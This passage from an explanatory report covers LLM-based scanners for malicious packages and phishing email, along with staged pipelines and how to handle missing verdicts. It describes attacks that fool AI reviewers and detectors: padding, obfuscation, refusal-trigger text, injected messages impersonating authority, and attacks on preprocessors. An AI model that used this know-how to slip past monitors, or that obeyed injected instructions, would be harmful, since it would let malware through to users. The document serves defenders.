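| Three stages, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% → 99.4% | 28.3% → 20.5% | 0.9% → 0.9% |
| Three stages, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% → 100% | 40.4% → 22.3% | 0% → 0.9% |

Coverage, which had ranged from 69.1% to 85.7%, rose to at least 98.8%, and the share of malicious files missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. Every combination analysed nearly all of the malicious files but still missed at least 15% of them.

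Much of the improvement seems to come from fitting more files into the context window. Without the top-three selection, the single-question scanner's three models together made about 46 fewer misses after preprocessing. In a separate comparison of verdicts on the same inputs before and after preprocessing, 27 misses became detections and 18 detections became misses, a net gain of nine. If that comparison covers the large files that the scanner could read both times, about 37 of the 46 came from files that had previously been too large. The test is therefore good evidence that CASHEWS helps with truncation, but weak evidence that it helps with dilution.

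### False alarms

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues designed CASHEWS partly to prevent false alarms about harmless encoded code, such as the false alarm about @kittycad/lib. But it didn't lower the false-positive rate in any of the six combinations. The increases were small, at worst from four false alarms to ten, but the test contained only 346 harmless files. Even Luna's result of no false alarms with a single question is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

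In a registry where one large file in a thousand was malicious, the single-question scanner with DeepSeek would have a precision of only about 9% at the rates in the table.

### Cost and speed

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report that CASHEWS cuts the cost of analysing large files by 34.6%, after accounting for preprocessing. A company can't expect both this saving and nearly full coverage, because reading files that the scanner used to skip adds to the bill. With the top-three selection, the total model bill rose in all six combinations, by between 2% and 100%. With Luna and a single question, for example, it rose from $6.26 to $12.07 for the 512 files. That is about two cents a file, so the extra coverage may well be worth the money.

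Preprocessing a large file took a median of 30 seconds, and about three minutes for files with more than 250,000 tokens. A registry could wait that long before publishing a package, though it would need many machines to handle a sudden wave of uploads.

Shortening names, strings and lists required the least computation. It took a median of 0.6 seconds and reduced the file by 19.3%, and in a tenth of the files it removed over three-quarters of the tokens. Slicing changed only 27% of the large files, and its median reduction among those was 0.6%. It often didn't run because 239 of the 512 files exceeded its limits on size and complexity, so it was least available for the large, complex files that most needed it.

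Decoding removed little text but could make the remaining text much clearer. In one package, DeepSeek had described a heavily obfuscated file as probably a legitimate advertising library. After the file was decoded, the model identified a function that sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address.

### Small files and commercial interests

The results were worse on the full collection, which consists mostly of small files. With CASHEWS, the three-stage scanner missed 14.1% of malicious files with GPT-5 nano, up from 10.5%, and 13.1% with Luna, up from 9.5%. With a single question instead of three stages, results changed by less than one percentage point in either direction. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that CASHEWS mainly suits large files, so a company should let the model read small ones in full.

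Socket sells package scanning, employs the researchers and paid for the study. Its staff labelled the packages, and the three-stage scanner is based on Socket's product. The researchers publish unfavourable results, including those on small files, which makes the study more credible, but an independent test would still be valuable.

### Comparing an email's source with what the recipient sees

Removing hidden text from an email doesn't change what the recipient reads. A filter could search the source for known ways of hiding text, but Barracuda found emails that combined several methods so that the text stayed hidden even if a filter undid one of them. A more general approach is to display the email as a mail program would and compare the result with the source.

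Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, looked for hidden text in a public archive of spam. For each email, they extracted all the text from the source, ignoring the formatting instructions. They also opened the email in a browser, took a screenshot, and used character-recognition software to read it. Words that appeared only in the source were probably hidden.

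To measure the difference, they used the Jaccard distance. If *S* is the set of different words in the source and *V* is the set of visible words, the distance is

$$d = 1 - \frac{|S \cap V|}{|S \cup V|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose an email shows 50 different words and a hidden story adds 150 others. The sets share 50 words out of 200, so the distance is 0.75. Hidden padding increases the distance, which makes the email more suspicious.

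The measure is much less sensitive to other kinds of hidden text. If the attacker instead uses invisible characters to split one of the 50 visible words in two, the source contains two fragments in place of that word. The two sets then share 49 of 52 words, a distance of only 0.06. In the study, emails with nothing hidden had an average distance of 0.07, so this trick would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences such as reading errors.

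Betts and colleagues checked 984 emails by hand and found hidden text in 370 (38%). In 214 of these, the attacker had added a longer passage, and in 186 they had broken up words. The average distance for emails with hidden text was 0.22. The 38% isn't an estimate for spam in general, because the researchers chose emails to cover different lengths, years and distances.

A filter could use the comparison to give the model only the visible text, so that a hidden story can't dilute the phishing message or change its apparent meaning. It could also tell the model, or another part of the filter, how much text the sender hid. The filter should still keep the sender's address and the destination of every link, which the recipient may not see but which help expose a fraud.

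Legitimate newsletters also hide content, but a tracking image adds no words, and an alternative layout for phones mostly repeats the visible ones. Neither should raise the distance much, whereas an irrelevant story would. Betts and colleagues studied only spam, so their results don't show how often this reasoning fails on legitimate mail.

Displaying every email is also slow and error-prone. Betts and colleagues doubt that character recognition is fast enough for a live filter, and they discarded 499 of their initial 1,483 emails because of language or processing errors. They also excluded emails that load images from the web, because those images may have since changed. A live filter has to handle such emails, and a sender can show one image to the filter and another to the recipient.

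### Can the preprocessor delete the attack?

Any software that removes text can remove the wrong text. CASHEWS probably did so in some of the 18 cases where a detection became a miss, although a model's answers can also vary by chance. An attacker who knows how CASHEWS works could do more damage. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say such an attacker might make slicing keep harmless code and discard the malicious part, or place malicious code in the middle of a long string that CASHEWS will shorten. They suggest improvements but report no test against such attacks.

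Removing malicious code doesn't always hide the attack, because what remains can look suspicious. In a package called regve, CASHEWS couldn't decode a compressed program and shortened it instead. DeepSeek's maliciousness score then rose from 0.3 to 0.9, even though its input contained less of the malicious code. The remaining code still showed that the file unpacked a hidden program and ran it.

The risk that preprocessing will remove the malicious line is also easier to accept when a file is too large for the context window. The scanner would otherwise truncate the file, which may also remove the line, or skip it, which leaves the line unread. If a file fits, a company can avoid the risk by giving the model the original.

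### Can attackers target the preprocessor itself?

The preprocessor handles files from strangers, so an attacker can submit a file that takes an enormous amount of time or memory to process. CASHEWS therefore limits each step. For example, the code it runs during decoding gets five seconds and 64 megabytes of memory. When a step reaches its limit, CASHEWS skips it or returns a less complete result. An attacker can still waste some computing time and keep the file long, but the scanner is then roughly as well off as it would have been without CASHEWS.

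These limits don't protect against a flaw in the sandbox, which could let malicious code escape and run on a system meant only to read packages. A company can reduce the damage by keeping passwords and other valuable data off the machine that does the preprocessing.

The published results don't show how well CASHEWS would work against attackers who target it. Every package in the test predates its publication, so attackers couldn't have designed the malicious ones to evade it.

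## How should the stages be combined, and who decides when the model gives no answer?

Denoising software can delete the wrong line, and a model can misjudge even a clean file, so neither should decide alone. ESET advises companies never to give one LLM sole authority to declare code safe. Companies must also choose which other checks to run, in what order, and what happens to an item when one of them fails.

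### The order of the stages

A sensible order for checking software packages is a fast filter, denoising, the language model, a sandbox test run and finally a human reviewer. Most packages are harmless, so the slow and expensive checks should receive only the few that still look doubtful.

The order of the stages matters because when one stage can end the inspection, later stages can't catch what it missed. In Cloudflare's detector for web scripts, a "benign" verdict from the graph neural network ends the inspection. This avoids running the LLM on most scripts, but malicious scripts that the network labels benign also never reach the LLM.

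Every stage will make some mistakes. The table shows which mistakes later stages can correct or the company can tolerate, and which mistakes the company has to keep rare.

| Stage | Tolerable error | Error to keep rare |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks known malware | Missing new malware | Blocking a harmless item |
| Filter that decides what skips the model | Sending on a harmless item | Clearing a malicious item |
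| Denoising | Leaving some noise | Deleting the malicious part |
| Language model | Flagging a harmless item for another check | Clearing a malicious item |
| Test run | Failing to trigger the attack | Clearing an item because nothing happened |
| Human review | Taking a long time | Releasing an item because time ran out |

A test run can show what a program does, such as collecting saved passwords and sending them away, however much library code surrounds the lines responsible. But a run in which nothing happens is weak evidence of safety, because a program can check for analysis tools and do nothing if it finds one. ESET reports that UAC-0099, the group behind GuardBreaker, has also checked victims' computers for tools such as IDA and Wireshark. Test runs are also slow, and *One Detector Fits All* argues that they are unsuitable for checking every PyPI upload in real time.

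### A cheap first stage on PyPI

The detector in *One Detector Fits All* is a good example of a first stage because its published results cover several settings. It scores each package in a few hundred milliseconds without using a language model. Software counts features of the package, such as calls to 215 sensitive functions and signs of encoded text, and a set of decision trees turns the counts into a score. The operator chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

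The researchers ran the detector at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in their 37-day trial on 91,949 releases, then calculated how it would have performed at other settings.

| False-positive rate | Malicious packages caught | Malicious packages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 (42.6%) | 124 | 81 |
| 1% | 180 (83.3%) | 36 | 781 |
| 10% | 196 (90.7%) | 20 | 9,152 |
| 30% | 208 (96.3%) | 8 | 27,478 |

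With the misses included, malicious packages made up about 0.23% of releases, more than twice the share the detector found. The true share may be higher, since this figure includes only packages that the researchers or public databases had identified.

At the 0.1% setting, more than half of the detector's alarms are real, so it is useful for flagging packages. It would be a bad way to clear them, because a registry that released every package that raised no alarm would have released 124 of the 216 malicious ones.

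The researchers chose this setting because PyPI's maintainers have only about 20 minutes a week for such reviews. PyPI started a malware-scanning project in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. At a minute per alert, the researchers estimate that their detector would require about 15 minutes of review a week. That estimate counts only false alarms, although a reviewer has to open every alert to find out whether it is real. At the same rate, the roughly 33 alerts a week that the trial produced would take more time than the maintainers have.

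If a language model checks the alarms before a person does, the detector can run at 10% instead. It would then send the model 9,348 packages, about a tenth of the total, and miss 20 malicious ones. If the model performed as well as IntelGuard did in its main test, with a detection rate of 98.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the two stages together would catch about 193 of the 216 malicious packages and raise about 46 false alarms. The model alone would catch about 213, but would have to read every package and would raise about 460 false alarms.

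The real benefit would probably be smaller. Harmless packages that the first detector flags are likely to be harder than average for the model too, so it might wrongly flag more than 0.5% of them.

Attackers can also target the first stage. The researchers encoded strings, renamed functions and kept adding useless code to malicious packages to lower their scores. On a benchmark, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 95.3% to 24.3%. Training the detector on such packages raised the rate to 86.8%, but the new test packages had the same kinds of changes as the training packages. A company that lets a first-stage filter clear items should therefore send a random sample of the cleared items to the model to find out what the filter misses.

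### Acting on the worst segment

After denoising, a file may still be long enough to hide a malicious signal. The software can split it into segments, ask the model to score each one, and judge the file by the highest score:

$$\text{file score} = \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k)$$

Suppose a malicious segment scores 0.9 and nine harmless ones score 0.1 each. The average is 0.18 and the maximum is 0.9. If the attacker adds 990 more harmless segments, the average falls to about 0.10. The maximum stays at 0.9, because added segments can raise it but never lower it.

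This works only if the malicious signal stays whole within one segment. If the software cuts the file every 500 tokens, an attacker can add 250 tokens at the top to shift where every boundary falls, and one boundary may then split the attack. Overlapping the segments by 100 tokens ensures that any signal of up to 100 tokens appears whole in at least one of them, but it creates about a quarter more segments.

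Moving the boundaries also changes which harmless text shares a segment with the attack, which can affect the segment's score. Cutting between functions or modules is better, and CASHEWS can often separate these even in a bundle. Padding elsewhere in the file then leaves the malicious segment unchanged. An attacker can still put padding inside the malicious function or spread the attack over several functions. Program slicing can help with both, because it doesn't depend on where the code is in the file.

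Checking a file in segments produces more false alarms. By the formula given earlier for reading in pieces, a false-positive rate of 0.2% per segment becomes about 9.5% for a file of 50 independent segments. Keeping the file's rate to 1% requires a rate of about 0.02% per segment. Confirming such a low rate would take a large test, since even zero false alarms on 15,000 harmless segments would only just support 0.02% with 95% confidence. The 9.5% figure is too high if false alarms tend to occur together, for example because the model flags every part of a particular library. A stricter threshold for flagging segments would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

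### LongPIBench

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors find prompt injection in long documents. The documents were scientific papers, CVs, code changes and email threads, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Each task had a collection of real documents and 100 generated with GPT-5.

Most of the nine detectors were nearly useless on whole documents. On the generated documents, two flagged everything, whether or not it contained an attack, and two others missed every attack. The detector PIShield did best on code changes, where it raised no false alarms and missed 13% of attacks, but it missed 85% of the attacks in email threads.

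Liu and colleagues then split the documents and flagged each one if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well at any size they tried. This is good evidence that splitting can't make a weak detector reliable, but weaker evidence about large language models that look for malicious code, because most of the detectors were small and all looked for prompt injection.

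A separate test measured how added harmless text affects an attack on an AI reviewer. The reviewer received a paper's abstract, the abstract and two more sections, or the whole paper, with the same attack each time. As the harmless text increased, the attack's success rate rose from 13% to 45% against PromptLocate, a defence that tries to find and remove injected text, and from 0% to 78% against MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

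The increase may have been larger. The published figures for the whole paper are the same as the averages across all four tasks, while the results listed elsewhere for papers alone are 56% and 100%. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the added text diluted the defence's signal or the position of the attack mattered.

The benchmark also supports ESET's advice not to give one model sole authority. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes when they contained no attack, and 86% when they contained a message impersonating someone in authority. Across the four tasks, such messages succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases, compared with a baseline of 8% without an attack. Thornton, however, found that false claims of approval barely affected whether models reported a vulnerability. A model may therefore be easier to manipulate when it must approve a change than when it only lists the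 problems.

### How much context should each segment have?

A harmless segment may look malicious when the model lacks the context that explains its purpose. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a filter that removes suspicious sentences before an AI agent reads a text. They also tested a version that was given the user's request but not the sentences around the one it was judging. On a benchmark with complex tasks and no attack, the agent's completion rate fell from 36.7% to 16.7% because this version removed too much. On a benchmark with shorter tasks, the missing context did no harm.

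A package scanner could give the model a short description of the package along with each segment, to show whether the package should need network calls. But the attacker usually writes that description, and misleading context can make malicious code look normal. The scanner should therefore keep the description short and treat it as a claim to check.

### Non-negative networks

The idea of a score that additions can't lower is older than LLM-based scanners. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built it into the detector itself. A simple detector gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and flags the item if the total reaches a threshold *t*. If *x*ᵢ is 1 when feature *i* is present and 0 when it is absent, the rule is

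$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge t$$

Ordinary training gives negative weights to features of harmless items, which is why adding good words defeated spam filters. Fleshman and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more. Harmless features then get a weight of zero, so adding them doesn't help an attacker. They applied the same restriction to every layer of a neural network.

The table shows how four detectors performed in tests against an attacker who knew exactly how each one worked but could only add material. It gives the share of malicious items that got through and the accuracy without an attack, each before and after the restriction.

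| Detector | Evasion | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads a program's bytes | 95.4% → 0.6% | 94.1% → 89.4% |
| Model that looks for short byte sequences | 100% → 0% | 95.5% → 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 100% → 0% | 96.5% → 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 100% → 0% | 99.7% → 93.6% |

The unrestricted detectors were easy to defeat. An attacker needed 41 harmless byte sequences to get every malicious program past the second detector, and only four or seven added words to get all the spam through.

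The remaining 0.6% arose because the neural network filled the unused space after a short program with a special symbol, which it had learned to treat as slightly suspicious. Added material replaced some of these symbols and so lowered the score. A guarantee about additions therefore fails if the added material pushes something else out of the input, as padding does when a scanner truncates a file.

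Most of the lost accuracy came from missed attacks. The neural network's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, and that of the filter for the 2006 emails fell from 99.3% to 82.0%. Fleshman and colleagues suggest running a restricted and an unrestricted detector together and relying on the restricted one when an attack seems to be under way. Neither detector protects against an attacker who rewrites or compresses the program instead of adding to it.

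With a standard LLM, adding benign text can lower the maliciousness score by diluting the signal. Scoring each segment separately and taking the maximum prevents this when the text is added to other segments, but not when it is added to the same segment as the malicious code.

### When does a second model help?

ESET also recommends checking an AI tool's verdict with other models and other kinds of analysis. How much a second model helps depends on whether it misses the same items. Suppose two models each miss 10% of attacks, and the system flags an item if either model does. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same items, 10% still get through and the second model has achieved nothing. In general, if each model misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*,

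$$\text{missed by both} = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If each model misses 10% of harmful items and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second model catches a little under half of what the first missed. It also adds false alarms, so if each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, the pair can flag up to 2%.

Detectors with different designs don't necessarily make different mistakes. Fleshman and colleagues defeated both a neural network and a byte-sequence model, which work in different ways, by adding harmless material to files. But they tailored the attack to each detector, so the result doesn't show that one padded file would have fooled both.

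Cloudflare's test suggests that models share some weaknesses but not others. Twenty comments made one model much worse and another better, so using both might have helped. But on scripts over 3MB, the models together missed most of the attacks. If the software cuts out the malicious lines when it shortens a file, a second model given the same shortened file can't find them either.

Cloudflare doesn't report which scripts each model missed. A company can find out for its own models by running both on the same known attacks and counting how many of the first model's misses the second one catches. That number matters more than the second model's overall detection rate. If it is low, the money is probably better spent on other evidence, such as test-running a program or checking an email's sender and links.

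### When no verdict comes back

A model may refuse to answer, take too long or return text that the software can't interpret. The software may also skip a file because it is too large or in an unknown format. ESET warns that attackers could create awkwardly structured files that a scanner reads only in part, or use file types that only their own tools can open.

If the software blocks an item only when it receives a "malicious" verdict, it fails open in all these cases. It is safer to release an item only after an explicit "benign" verdict on the whole item. A "benign" verdict on a shortened file shouldn't count unless the removed part is known to be harmless.

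Failing open is dangerous even if missing verdicts are rare on ordinary items. An attacker who has found text that reliably triggers a refusal can put it in every file, and the system will catch none of them.

The software can hold an item back without calling it malicious. It can first try the model again, then use one from another provider, since a refusal trigger that stops one model may not stop another. If both attempts fail, it can run the program in a sandbox or ask a person to decide. The item stays on hold until one of these checks gives a good reason to release it.

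How to handle a missing verdict depends on the system. A registry can delay publication, and an email filter can quarantine a message. Datadog's auditor reads code after developers have merged it, when it is too late to block the merge, so a missing verdict should alert an engineer just as a "malicious" one does. Where Copilot's approval counts towards a merge, a review that failed or covered only some of the files shouldn't count as an approval.

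### Could attackers swamp the reviewers?

If the system fails closed, attackers could create a review backlog by submitting thousands of items that produce no verdict. Honest users would have to wait, and tired reviewers might start approving items without reading them. ESET warns of a related tactic, in which attackers steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay.

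The objection is serious for a registry with few staff. PyPI received about 17,400 releases a week during the 37-day trial. If the model gave no verdict on only 0.1% of them and a person spent one minute on each of those, the work would take up almost all of the 20 minutes available, even without an attack.

Human review therefore has to be the last resort for a missing verdict. A file that makes one model refuse should reach a person only if the other model and the test run also fail to produce a verdict. For files that are too large or unreadable, a registry could automatically reject the upload and ask for a smaller or unobfuscated version, so that the publisher does the extra work.

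Reviewers can also deal with many files at once. *One Detector Fits All* grouped nearly all of the 92 packages it caught into 22 campaigns. Packages in a campaign shared almost all their malicious code and usually appeared within a few days of each other. If software groups the held files this way, a reviewer who finds one malicious file can reject the whole group. Releasing a whole group is riskier because an attacker could hide one malicious file among hundreds of harmless near-copies. A decision to release should therefore apply only to identical files.

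Limiting the number of held files per account would stop one publisher from filling the queue. Attackers can open more accounts, so a registry could also review files from new accounts in a separate queue, where a flood wouldn't delay established developers. Files from established accounts still need the full inspection, because the Miasma attackers published malicious versions of packages that people already used.

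A big enough flood of uploads will cause delays whatever the registry does. Attacks have already forced PyPI to temporarily stop accepting new projects and new users. Such a pause harms honest developers, but they can see it, and it ends when the registry reopens. If the registry had failed open instead, the same flood would have let malware through to users while the reviewers were busy.

Delays do more harm in email, where a held message may be urgent. A filter could deliver the text with its links and attachments disabled until a check succeeds. Disabling them wouldn't stop a fraudulent invoice that only gives new bank details in its text, so the filter should also warn the recipient that the message has not been checked.
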